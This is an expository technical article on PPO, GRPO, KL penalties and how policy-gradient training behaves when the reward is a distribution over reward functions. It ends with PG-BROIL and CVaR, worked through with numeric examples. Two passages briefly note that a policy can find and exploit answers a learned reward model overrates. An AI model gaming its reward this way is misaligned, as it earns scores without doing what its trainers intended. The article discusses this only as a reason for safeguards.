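# Proximal policy optimisation and its alternatives when the reward is a distribution over reward functions

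## PPO and the idea of a distribution over reward functions

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by acting and receiving a numerical reward. A team at the AI company OpenAI published it in 2017. Researchers first used it on simulated robots and video games, and it later became a standard way to tune language models with human feedback. In all these uses, PPO increases the reward that a single fixed reward function assigns to the system's behaviour. Many trainers instead have a distribution over reward functions, which is a set of candidate functions with a probability or a population share for each. They may be unsure which function is right, serve people who want different things, or be building an assistant for users whose goals it cannot observe.

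### Policies, returns and the policy gradient

A policy π assigns a probability π(a|s) to each possible action a in a given situation, or state, s. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action is a choice of the next token (a word or piece of a word). A reward function assigns each action, or each complete answer, a number for how good it is.

Rewards can arrive at many steps, so the trainer adds them up. The return from step t is

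G_t = r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + …

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Work on language models usually sets γ to 1, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, because the thing to judge is the whole answer. The value of a state, V(s), is the return that the policy can expect from there on.

The policy is a neural network with adjustable parameters θ, and the trainer wants to move θ so that the expected return rises. The difficulty is that the reward function may be a black box with no derivative to follow. Policy-gradient methods get around this with a small piece of calculus. Write the expected return as a sum over possible episodes τ, each with probability p_θ(τ) and total reward R(τ). Since ∇p = p ∇log p, the gradient of that sum is the expected value of R(τ) ∇log p_θ(τ). The logarithm splits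 the probability of an episode into a sum of terms, and only the policy's own terms depend on θ. What remains is

∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) Σ_t ∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t) ]

The factor ∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t) is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely, and the reward simply multiplies it. The trainer can estimate the whole expression by running the policy and averaging.

Such estimates are noisy. If every answer earns between 0.8 and 1.0, the formula pushes up the probability of every sampled answer, and the useful signal lies in the small differences between these large pushes. Subtracting the expected return V(s) from the return removes much of the noise without changing the average gradient. The result is called the advantage, and it measures how much better an action turned out than the policy's average result in that situation. An answer that earns 0.9 has an advantage of +0.3 if the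 expected return was 0.6, but −0.05 if it was 0.95, in which case the update makes the answer less likely.

### One round of PPO

The plain policy gradient justifies one update per batch of data. Collecting data takes a lot of time and compute, so trainers would like to make several updates on the same batch, but doing so often changes the policy so much that performance collapses. The earlier method of trust region policy optimisation prevents this with a hard limit on how far the policy may move, but it requires a fairly complicated computation. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method meant to get similar stability from ordinary gradient ascent. One round of the method runs as follows.

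1. The trainer freezes a copy of the current policy, π_old, and runs it to collect rollouts, which are recorded stretches of states and actions.
2. The reward function scores each step of each rollout with one number, r_t.
3. A value function, usually a second neural network, learns to predict the return from each state. Its loss is the squared gap between prediction and observed return. In practice this fitting goes on alongside the policy update in step 7, so the advantages of one round rest on the value function of the round before.
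4. The trainer estimates an advantage Â_t for each action. The building block is δ_t = r_t + γV(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t), the amount by which one step went better than predicted. The estimate adds up the δ terms from step t onward, with later ones shrinking by a factor γλ each time. The setting λ trades noise in the rewards against errors in the value function.
5. As the policy changes, the trainer tracks the probability ratio ρ_t = π_θ(a_t|s_t) / π_old(a_t|s_t). It starts at 1. If an action had probability 0.2 when the data came in and now has 0.3, its ratio is 1.5.
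6. The objective clips this ratio to the interval from 1 − ε to 1 + ε and takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms.
7. The trainer runs several passes of gradient ascent on the result, discards the batch and begins again with the new policy as π_old.

The clipped objective of step 6, averaged over the batch, is

L(θ) = E[ min( ρ_t Â_t , clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â_t ) ]

According to OpenAI's announcement of the algorithm, ε is usually 0.1 or 0.2. For the action whose ratio has reached 1.5, with ε = 0.2 and an advantage of +1, the unclipped term is 1.5 and the clipped term is 1.2, so the minimum is 1.2. Small changes in θ don't change the clipped term, so the gradient is zero. The action was good, but the policy has already moved far enough toward it on this batch. With an advantage of −1, the terms are −1.5 and −1.2, so the minimum is −1.5, and the gradient is nonzero and pushes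 the action's probability down. A bad action can gain probability because all actions share the same parameters, so an update that favours one action can also make others more likely. When the ratio is below 1 − ε, the gradient is zero if the advantage is negative and pushes the probability up if the advantage is positive.

| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect on the action's probability |
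|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | none |
| 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | pushes it down |
| 0.5 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | pushes it up |
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | none |

Clipping removes the incentive to move the policy further in a direction that already looks beneficial, but leaves it free to correct a mistake. Schulman and colleagues tested the effect of clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. The same objective with no clipping or penalty averaged −0.39, mostly because it scored far below the random policy on one task.

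Clipping is still a heuristic. Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, point out that it stops further movement once the ratio has left the interval but does not limit the size of the single step that takes it there. They also tested clipped PPO on a problem with 100 actions, where half gave no reward, nearly all the rest gave about 0.5 and one gave 1. In about half the runs, it settled on the actions worth about 0.5 because it kept raising their probability before it had sampled the best one. This is a reason to distinguish which policy an objective favours from whether the algorithm finds that policy.

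### Where the single number enters

In PPO, the reward function produces the score r_t in step 2. Step 3 fits the value function to those scores, and step 4 combines the scores with the value function's predictions to compute the advantage Â_t. The clipped objective depends on the reward only through Â_t, which is one number per action.

If one reward function scores an answer 1 and another scores it 0, the trainer has to combine the scores into one number before step 4 or change the algorithm, because PPO has no input for the disagreement between them.

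The most widely used variant of PPO, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), keeps this feature. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to avoid training a value function, which for a language model is typically another network about as large as the policy. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question, 64 in the original experiments, and scores each with one number. The advantage of an answer is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0, their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, and every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's ratio and clipping. The drawback, as *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) notes, is that a group average does not show which step within an episode deserves the credit.

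How common each method is depends on the task. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), counts PPO among the most widely adopted algorithms for training on human preferences. GRPO is more common for reasoning problems with checkable answers. Wolfe's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* calls it the most common choice for open reasoning models, and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributes its popularity to its efficiency and to the success of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with it. *MM-Doc-R1* (2026) still describes PPO as the most widely adopted method for language models overall, with GRPO gaining. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, the Chinese developer Z.ai used GRPO for earlier GLM models but switched to PPO for GLM-5.2 because its long tasks had to run in pieces that were hard to average as a group.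 All of these are descriptions by people in the field rather than counts of training runs.

### Reward models and the KL penalty

A simulated robot can earn reward for distance covered. No such formula exists for a helpful answer, so trainers learn one from people. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better, and a reward model, a network trained on these comparisons, learns to predict a reward for any answer. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

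P(annotator prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If two answers have equal rewards, each is equally likely to be preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. The trainer picks the reward function that makes the recorded choices most likely. In practice, the network is a language model whose output layer is replaced with one that produces a single number. Liu and colleagues stress that comparisons can reveal only differences in reward. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt would leave the fit to the data unchanged.

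A reward model is an imperfect stand-in, and a policy under pressure to raise its output will find answers that the model overrates. Trainers therefore usually add a charge for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers y that the new policy produces, and it is zero when the two policies agree. With strength β, the trainer now maximises

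J(π) = E_π[ r(y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

PPO implementations commonly subtract the KL penalty from the reward at each token, so it also becomes part of the single number in step 2. The original GRPO puts the penalty directly into the objective.

This objective has an exact optimum. Gather both terms under one logarithm, and J(π) becomes −β times the average of log[ π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ]. Let Z be the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, and define

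π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Let π* be the reward-tilted distribution, π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, which reweights the reference policy by the exponential of the scaled reward, with Z as the normalising constant. The KL-regularised objective J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) then equals β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence in the second is smallest when π equals π*, so π* is the optimal policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof in this form.

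Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equal probability and their rewards are 1 and 0. Then π* gives the better answer a probability of 52.5% at β = 10, 73% at β = 1 and 98% at β = 0.25. Comparisons cannot determine a constant added to both rewards, but the constant does not affect π* because it cancels when we normalise by Z.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without a KL term, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer, however close the runner-up. They call this distribution collapse, and it happens even with a perfect reward function. They prefer to interpret π*, the optimum with the KL term, as a Bayesian update in which the reference policy is the prior and the reward is evidence. Lambert reports that KL penalties have become less common with the turn to reasoning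 tasks and that many training codebases now switch them off, so a formula for the optimum that contains β does not describe those runs.

### Three ways to end up with several reward functions

The discussion so far assumed a single reward function r. A distribution over reward functions replaces r with candidates R₁, R₂, …, each with a weight. The same notation covers three situations that require different behaviour.

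In the simplest of them, there is one true reward function, which the trainer does not know. A finite set of comparisons rarely identifies it. If the answers that annotators preferred were both longer and more accurate, a function that rewards length fits the data about as well as one that rewards accuracy. The weights are then degrees of belief, and Bayes' rule updates them. Suppose two candidates start at 50% each, and an annotator prefers answer A to answer B. A's reward is 2 higher than B's under R₁ and 1 lower under R₂. The Bradley–Terry model gives this choice a probability of 0.88 under R₁ and 0.27 under R₂, so the belief in R₁ rises to 77%. With enough informative comparisons, the distribution narrows toward one function. Standard training keeps only the best-fitting candidate. *DeepSeekMath* acknowledges that existing methods rely fully on the reward signal, even though about 20%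 of the labels in one carefully annotated dataset of reasoning steps were wrong.

The distribution can instead describe a population. Different people then have different reward functions, each correct for its owner, and the weights are shares of the population. More data makes the estimated shares more accurate but does not reduce the spread. Collecting more comparisons will not make a user who wants blunt criticism agree with one who wants encouragement. Korbak and colleagues cite two well-known studies in which pairs of annotators agreed 68% and 72% of the time, and they see the frequent disagreement as a problem for the idea of a single ground-truth reward.

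Those agreement rates alone cannot distinguish differences in preference from mistakes. If all annotators shared one reward function and each independently picked the better answer 83% of the time, two of them would agree in about 72% of cases (0.83² + 0.17²). A trainer who wants to separate the two explanations needs repeated judgements from the same people. The mix of preferences among annotators may also differ from the mix among eventual users. Korbak and colleagues observe that most studies recruited annotators only in the United States, or only in the United States and Southeast Asia.

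A hidden goal differs from both because each episode has a new reward function, which the user knows and the assistant cannot see. Two users may paste in an essay and ask for a shorter version, one to meet a word limit and the other to make it easier to read. Within each episode there is a right answer, and the user's later messages and corrections carry evidence about it. The assistant can therefore learn about the goal by asking a question, or by making a small edit and waiting for the reaction, which would be pointless if it already knew the goal. However long training runs, the assistant starts every episode uncertain about the goal, and only evidence from within that episode reduces the uncertainty.

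A changing goal calls for a distribution over reward functions only if the goal is hidden from the policy. In one of the tasks Schulman and colleagues used to demonstrate PPO, a simulated humanoid runs toward a target that moves to a new random position every 200 steps, or whenever the robot reaches it. The robot turns and heads for each new position, which it can do only if its input contains the target's location. PPO is therefore optimising a single reward function over states that include the target. If the target were removed from the input, the task would become a hidden-goal problem.

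A trainer can ignore these distinctions, draw a candidate reward function at random for each rollout, and run PPO unchanged. In the simplest case, this amounts to training on the mean reward function, which is the average of the candidates weighted by their probabilities.

### Two neighbouring ideas

Distributional reinforcement learning differs from learning with a distribution over reward functions. It starts from a single known reward function and studies the spread of returns caused by randomness in the environment and the policy. A bet that pays 10 or 0 on the toss of a fair coin has an expected reward of 5. So does an answer that is worth 10 under R₁ and 0 under R₂, if each candidate has probability one half. Over a thousand repetitions, the bet will average close to 5 per round, but the answer will earn either 10 every time or 0 every time, depending on which function is true, so repetition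 does not average out the risk. Adding random noise to the scores of one reward function does not create a distribution over reward functions, because the noise does average out with repetition.

The reward-tilted distribution π* is a distribution over answers, derived from a single reward function, so it is also different from a distribution over reward functions. Some methods, such as FlowRL, train a policy to match a distribution of this kind so that it keeps producing several good answers. Such a policy can be very diverse even when the trainer is certain about the reward, and a trainer who is unsure which of two reward functions is right can still end up with a policy that always gives the same answer.

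## What PPO learns when the reward function is drawn from a distribution

If the trainer draws a reward function at random for each rollout, PPO trains the policy on the mean reward function, because expected return is linear in the reward. This holds as long as neither the policy's input nor the environment's behaviour depends on the draw.

### Why only the mean counts

Let the candidates R₁, …, R_N have probabilities p₁, …, p_N, and write R_i(τ) for the total reward that R_i gives to an episode τ. The policy has no information about i, so it produces each episode with the same probability p_θ(τ) whichever candidate applies. The expected return, averaged over episodes and reward functions, is

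Σ_i p_i Σ_τ p_θ(τ) R_i(τ) = Σ_τ p_θ(τ) Σ_i p_i R_i(τ) = Σ_τ p_θ(τ) R̄(τ)

where R̄ = Σ_i p_i R_i is the mean reward function. The derivation only swaps the order of two sums. Since the two sides are equal for every setting of θ, their gradients are equal too. Two trainers may have candidates that disagree mildly or violently, but if the candidates average to the same R̄, both trainers have given PPO the same objective.

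PPO still optimises the mean reward, R̄, when a KL penalty is added, because the penalty depends only on the policy and the reference policy. The optimum is then the reward-tilted distribution for R̄.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved the result for problems with many steps. They wanted to infer a reward function from an expert's behaviour, but found that several reward functions usually fit, so they needed a way to choose a policy given a probability distribution over them. They write the value of a state under a fixed policy as w · R, where R lists the reward of every state and w lists the expected number of visits to each, with later visits discounted. The policy affects only w and the uncertainty affects only R, so the expected value is w · R̄, where R̄ is the mean reward function. They also claim that the mean reward function is optimal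 for several non-linear ways of adding up losses across states, but their argument supports only the plain sum. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, extend the result to continuous states and to any distribution over reward functions, provided returns are bounded.

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers a Gaussian belief about rewards, under which the difference in return between two policies is also Gaussian. The mean of this difference depends on the mean rewards, and its variance depends on the covariances of the rewards. Maximising expected return uses only the mean of the difference.

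### Three answers and two reward functions

In a small example, a language model can give one of three answers to a prompt. The reward function is r1 with probability 0.6 and r2 with probability 0.4. Answer A is ideal under r1 and worthless under r2, B is the reverse, and C is fairly good under both. The model makes a single choice, with no later steps. According to Liu and colleagues, many methods for training on human preferences also treat a whole answer as a single choice.

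| Answer | Reward under r1 | Reward under r2 | Mean reward | Optimal probability with KL penalty, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 57% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 8% |
| C | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 35% |

Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy always gives answer A, and PPO will reach that policy if it explores enough. A's reward is 0.45 higher than C's under r1 and 0.55 lower under r2. The average difference is 0.05 in A's favour, with a standard deviation of 0.49, but PPO's objective includes only the average.

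The last column assumes that the reference policy gives each answer a probability of one third. The weights are then e⁶, e⁴ and e^5.5, or about 403, 55 and 245, which gives the percentages in the table. C gets 35% because its mean reward is close to A's, not as a hedge against r2. A trainer who was certain that the rewards were 0.6, 0.4 and 0.55 would get the same policy.

### The spread comes back as noise

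PPO estimates its gradient from samples, and there the disagreement between reward functions does matter. Let g be the gradient estimate from one rollout τ scored with one randomly drawn reward function. The law of total variance splits its variance in two:

Var(g) = Var_τ( E[g | τ] ) + E_τ[ Var(g | τ) ]

The first term is the noise that would remain if the trainer scored each rollout with the mean reward function. The second term comes from drawing the reward function at random. For one parameter, it equals the average over rollouts of the product of (∇log p_θ(τ))² and the variance of R_i(τ) across the candidates.

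In the example, the uniform policy has an expected reward of 0.517. Under this policy, A has an advantage of +0.083 when scored with the mean reward function. When scored with one randomly drawn function, its advantage is +0.483 in 60% of cases and −0.517 in the rest. The true gradient for A's logit, the number that the network converts into A's probability, is 0.028. A single-rollout estimate of this gradient has a variance of 0.0008 with the mean reward function and 0.0452 with a random draw. Reducing the standard error to the size of the gradient takes about one rollout with the mean reward function and 59 with random draws.

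Scoring each rollout with several reward functions reduces this noise. If the trainer makes K independent draws and averages the scores, the second term shrinks by a factor of K, so four draws bring the total variance in the example down to about 0.012. Scoring with every candidate and weighting by probability removes the second term. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) score every rollout under all of their candidate reward functions in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*. The additional scoring takes more computation but no extra rollouts, which are often the bottleneck. Scoring may take a larger share of the computation for language models, where each candidate can itself be a large network.

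Drawing one reward function for a whole batch is worse than drawing one per rollout, because all the rollouts share the same error and a bigger batch can't average it out. In the example, the variance of the gradient for A's logit would stay above 0.026 however many rollouts the batch contained.

Another remedy is to give the drawn reward function to the baseline, the expected return that PPO subtracts from the observed return. Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2018) study this in *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* for random inputs that the policy doesn't control, such as wind or job arrivals at a server. They prove that a baseline can use the input without biasing the gradient if the input is independent of the action given what the policy observes. This is because, for any fixed input, the baseline multiplies Σ_a π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s), which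 is the gradient of the total probability of the actions and therefore zero.

An example from Mao and colleagues shows how such noise builds up over long episodes. A walker steps forward or back at random, a coin toss also pushes it forward or back, and the reward is the sum of the two movements. With the ordinary baseline, the coin tosses add 1/(4(1 − γ²)²) to the variance of the gradient, which is about 7 at a discount factor of 0.9 and over 600 at 0.99. In experiments with PPO on three simulated robots, they found that baselines with access to the input multiplied test reward by between 1.42 and 3.5. These inputs were physical disturbances and a moving target rather than competing views of what is good, so the size of the gain may not carry over.

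In the three-answer example, this remedy has no effect at the start of training, because the uniform policy earns 0.517 under both r1 and r2, so the baseline is the same for both. A baseline corrects for one reward function giving higher rewards overall, but not for disagreement about which answer is better. It would help if r2 gave every answer 5 points more, which is possible because comparisons between answers do not determine such a constant. Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) use the law of total variance to make a similar point in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*. In one simulated task, a more elaborate baseline could remove much less variance than it left in place.

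Clipping also treats separate scores differently from averaged ones. Suppose that, after a few gradient steps on a batch, A's probability ratio has reached 1.3, with ε = 0.2. Under the mean reward function, A's advantage is positive and clipping stops the update. With separate draws, the rollouts scored by r1 are clipped too, but those scored by r2 have a negative advantage and still lower A's probability. Each new batch begins with a ratio of 1, where clipping is inactive and the expected gradient is that of the mean reward function. The two procedures therefore have the same objective, though the policy may change differently during training. Averaging the scores before computing advantages removes this difference.

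### The case for maximising the mean

The mean reward function takes the distribution into account, and maximising it can select a compromise answer if that answer's reward is high enough. If C's reward were raised to 0.65 under both r1 and r2, PPO's optimum would become C, although C is not the highest-reward answer under either function. Training on only the more probable function, r1, would still give A.

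Expected-utility theory also offers a defence of maximising expected reward. If someone's preferences between gambles satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which are consistency conditions, we can represent those preferences by a utility function whose expected value the person maximises. Suppose the rewards in the example are utilities in this sense. A reward of 0.55 for C then means that C is as good as a 55% chance of an ideal answer and a 45% chance of a worthless one. Answer A offers a 60% chance of an ideal answer, so it is better. Anyone who still prefers C should have given it a higher reward. On this view, the rewards should already include any caution about risk, so adding more to the objective would count it twice.

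Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, apply the same reasoning to an agent that is unsure which ethical theory is right. If the theories' rewards are on a common scale, the agent can weight each reward by its credence, or degree of belief, in that theory and run ordinary reinforcement learning on the sum.

Switching from reward to regret doesn't help someone who objects to answer A. Regret is the gap between the best possible return under a reward function and the policy's return. The best possible return does not depend on the policy, so minimising average regret is the same as maximising average return. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses this to show that the optimal policy for the mean reward function minimises expected regret. In the example, the average regrets are 0.40 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.45 for C. Only a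 rule that treats large regrets as disproportionately bad would favour C, whose regret is never more than 0.45, over A, whose regret can be 1.

I think this defence is strong when the rewards already reflect the right attitude to risk, they use the same units, and there is nothing more to learn before acting. In applied settings, the first two conditions are often doubtful.

### Rare errors and missing risks

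Rewards learned from comparisons may not be utilities. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they describe how often annotators choose one answer over another, and annotators usually haven't expressed preferences between gambles. A reward of 0.55 therefore need not mean that C is worth a 55% chance of the ideal answer. If a worthless answer could injure someone, a trainer may reasonably reject A because of its 40% chance of failure, despite its higher mean reward.

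The mean reward still accounts properly for a rare disaster if the candidate reward functions include it and give it a suitably large negative reward. Suppose a third candidate with probability 1% gives A a reward of −10 and C the usual 0.55, and the other probabilities shrink to make room. A's mean falls to about 0.49, and C becomes the best answer. If the candidates' reward for the disaster isn't negative enough, a trainer may want an objective that gives bad outcomes extra weight, such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result over the worst part of the distribution.

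### Rewards on different scales

The most fragile assumption is that a reward of 1 means the same under r1 as under r2. Doubling every reward in r2 doesn't change how r2 ranks the answers or, without a KL penalty, which policy is optimal under r2 alone. But the means become 0.6 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.77 for C, so PPO switches from A to B. A has the highest mean for any multiplier below about 1.23, C from there to 1.83, and B above that. Adding a constant to r2 doesn't change the ranking of the means because it shifts all three by the same amount.

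Ecoffet and Lehman illustrate the difficulty with one theory that measures value in "utils" and another that measures it in "micro-utils". The second gets far too much influence for no moral reason. They doubt that theories as different as utilitarianism and deontology, which judges acts by rules, have a common scale.

Ordinary preference data can cause the same problem. Suppose two groups care equally about the difference between two answers, but one chooses the better answer 73% of the time and the other, perhaps because it reads more carefully, 88% of the time. Separate Bradley–Terry models would give the groups reward gaps of about 1 and 2. Averaging those rewards would give the second group twice the influence per person, even though its larger gap reflects more consistent choices rather than a stronger preference.

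One response is to rescale each reward function before averaging. Ecoffet and Lehman propose variance voting, which divides each theory's values by their standard deviation across the available actions and then weights the results by credence. In the example, r1 and r2 start with equal standard deviations, so A wins, and multiplying r2 by any positive number does not change this outcome.

A drawback of variance voting is that irrelevant options can change the outcome. For example, adding an answer D worth −3 under r1 and 0 under r2 makes r1's standard deviation nearly four times as large as r2's, even though nobody would choose D over C. This reduces r1's influence so much that variance voting now selects B. D would not change the outcome if the rewards were averaged without scaling.

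An alternative is Nash voting, in which each theory has a fixed budget of votes to cast for or against actions. This satisfies the principle that a theory's influence should depend only on its credence, but Ecoffet and Lehman find that it can only select an action that is some theory's favourite. It could therefore never select answer C, even if C scored 0.99 under both reward functions. There seems to be no neutral way to combine rewards whose scales are unrelated.

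Trainers who use GRPO may be rescaling rewards without intending to, because GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the scores in its group. If the trainer draws one reward function per group, this division cancels any multiplier on r2, and training resembles variance voting. If the trainer instead averages the rewards before normalising, doubling r2 still changes the answer from A to B.

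### Fairness and variety

When the weights are population shares, always giving A leaves 40% of people with a worthless answer. Maximising the mean allows this because the majority's gains outweigh the minority's losses. A trainer who thinks each group is owed a tolerable result will want C or some other arrangement, even if every reward is accurate and on the same scale.

A trainer may also want varied answers for their own sake, but the mean reward function does not reward variety. Without a KL penalty, a single answer maximises it, as with any one reward function, and a mixture does equally well only when answers tie for the highest reward. Varying answers at random is also a poor way to satisfy different people when the policy can't tell them apart. Matching the population by giving A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time would yield an average reward of 0.52, less than either A or C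 alone.

### Giving the policy evidence

If the policy's input includes the reward function, PPO's objective no longer reduces to a single mean reward. The policy becomes π(a|s, i), so the probability of an episode depends on i, and p_θ(τ) can no longer be taken out of the average. In the example, the policy can learn to give A under r1 and B under r2, for an expected reward of 1. PPO needs no modification. In the terms of Mao and colleagues, an observed input is part of the state, like the position of the humanoid robot's target in the original PPO experiments.

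Partial evidence also helps. For each piece of evidence, the policy should maximise the mean reward under the updated belief. Schwarzer and colleagues prove this by applying the linearity result to the posterior, the distribution over reward functions given the evidence. Suppose the policy receives a signal that names the true reward function with a known accuracy:

| Accuracy of the signal | Best answer if it names r1 | Best answer if it names r2 | Expected reward |
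|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | A | A | 0.60 |
| 60% | A | C | 0.62 |
| 80% | A | B | 0.80 |
| 100% | A | B | 1.00 |

At 60% accuracy, a signal for r2 makes the two reward functions equally likely. A and B then each have a mean reward of 0.5, and C, the compromise, becomes the best answer. C is best only when the evidence leaves the two reward functions about equally likely.

Schwarzer and colleagues also tested a version in which the evidence shapes the reward function that PPO receives. They trained a network on 1,280 simulated robot tasks to predict rewards from behaviour. With enough data and a squared-error loss, such a network's prediction approaches the posterior mean. In one test, the only evidence about where to place an object was a set of gestures toward the goal, with no object picked up. PPO policies trained on the inferred rewards covered 82% of the distance to the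 goal on average, compared with 90% for policies trained on the true rewards. Three methods that imitated the gestures made no progress. The training data needed to cover the regions a policy might explore, because otherwise the inferred rewards sometimes had errors that the policy could exploit.

### Gathering evidence during an episode

So far, the model has received evidence about the reward function without asking, but an assistant that isn't told its goal may have to ask. Suppose the model in the example can ask the user which reward function applies, with a penalty of 0.1, and the user replies truthfully. Asking and then giving the right answer yields a return of 0.9, compared with 0.6 for giving A immediately. Average return is still the right objective, and it favours asking, as long as the policy's input includes the conversation history.

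The trainer has to score each conversation with either the reward function that produced the user's replies or weights updated on those replies. The replies depend on the true reward function, so the episode probabilities do too. For example, a conversation in which the user names r2 can occur only under r2. Scoring with the original weights of 0.6 and 0.4 reduces noise when the policy has no evidence about the reward function. Here, it would make A appear to be the best answer after every reply, so asking would only lower the score by 0.1.

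Even with correct scores, asking is hard for PPO to learn because a question increases the reward only if the policy already uses the reply. Early in training, a policy might give answer A whatever the user says. Asking then lowers its reward from 0.6 to 0.5, so the gradient reduces the probability of asking. The policy may stop asking before it has collected enough replies to learn how to use them.

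## PG-BROIL: weighing average return against the worst reward functions

PG-BROIL, which Javed and colleagues introduced in 2021, is for trainers who cannot ask which reward function is true and would not accept a 40% chance of a worthless answer. It keeps nearly all of PPO but changes the objective. The name stands for Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning. The method maximises

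λ E_R[ v(π, R) ] + (1 − λ) CVaR_α[ v(π, R) ]

where v(π, R) is the expected return of policy π under reward function R. The left-hand term is the return under the mean reward function. The right-hand term is the average return under the reward functions for which the policy does worst. The trainer chooses λ, between 0 and 1, and α, which sets how much of the distribution counts as the worst part. This λ has no connection with the λ in PPO's advantage estimate.

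### Value at risk and CVaR

A policy has an expected return under each candidate reward function, and the candidates' probabilities make these returns a distribution. The value at risk, VaR_α, is the largest x such that the return is at least x with probability α. At α = 0.95, it is roughly the 5th percentile. The conditional value at risk, CVaR_α, is the average of the worst 1 − α of the distribution, here the worst 5%.

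VaR does not measure how bad the returns get beyond the percentile. If the return under the worst 1% of reward functions fell from −10 to −10,000, VaR at α = 0.95 would not change. Finding the policy with the best VaR is also NP-hard. CVaR depends on the whole tail and is much easier to optimise.

With only a few candidates, the edge of the tail may fall in the middle of one candidate's probability. The Rockafellar form of CVaR handles this case:

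CVaR_α[X] = max_σ ( σ − E[(σ − X)₊] / (1 − α) ), with (x)₊ = max(0, x)

Here σ is a trial threshold. Raising σ increases the expression while the returns below σ have a total probability less than 1 − α, and decreases it once they have more. The maximum is therefore at the edge of the tail, where the expression equals the tail's average.

In the three-answer example, let the tail be the worst 40%, so α = 0.6.

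| Answer | Mean return | CVaR, worst 40% | PG-BROIL objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60λ |
| B | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40λ |
| C | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

A beats C only if λ exceeds 11/12, or about 0.92, so a trainer who puts 90% of the weight on the average still gets C. A smaller tail gives the same threshold, because A already earns 0 in the worst 40%.

The objective is also equivalent to an average return under changed beliefs about the reward function. For a policy that does worse under r2, it equals a mean with weight 0.6λ on r1 and 1 − 0.6λ on r2. At λ = 0.5 these weights are 0.3 and 0.7, although the trainer actually assigns r1 and r2 probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. For a policy that does worse under r1, the extra weight goes to r1 instead.

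### Two side effects of using the tail

PG-BROIL averages over the policy's own random choices before it measures risk. A policy that picks A or B with equal probability has an expected return of 0.5 under both reward functions, so its CVaR is also 0.5, even though every user gets either an ideal answer or a worthless one. C is still better at 0.55, but if its return were only 0.45, training with λ = 0 would favour the random policy. That may suit a robot that repeats a task many times, but it is a poor way to limit risk when a single answer has high stakes.

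The tail also depends on constants added to each reward function, which do not affect the choice under the mean. If every reward under r2 were 5 lower, the mean would still favour A, but r2 would be the worst case for every answer, and PG-BROIL would choose B for any λ below 0.75. Comparisons between answers do not determine these constants, so a trainer who learns reward functions from comparisons has to fix them in some other way.

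One remedy is to measure baseline regret, the policy's return minus a baseline policy's return under the same reward function. This cancels the constant, but the result then depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a demonstrator who always gives A, A scores 0 under both functions, while C scores −0.45 under r1. The objective then favours A at every λ.

### BROIL, the linear-programming version

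Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) introduced this objective in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, named it BROIL, and solved it exactly for problems with finitely many states and known dynamics. The unknowns are the expected numbers of times the policy takes each action in each state, with later times discounted. The return under any one reward function is linear in these numbers. The Rockafellar form adds σ as another unknown, and the whole problem becomes a linear program, which standard software can solve. Problems with thousands of states took a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

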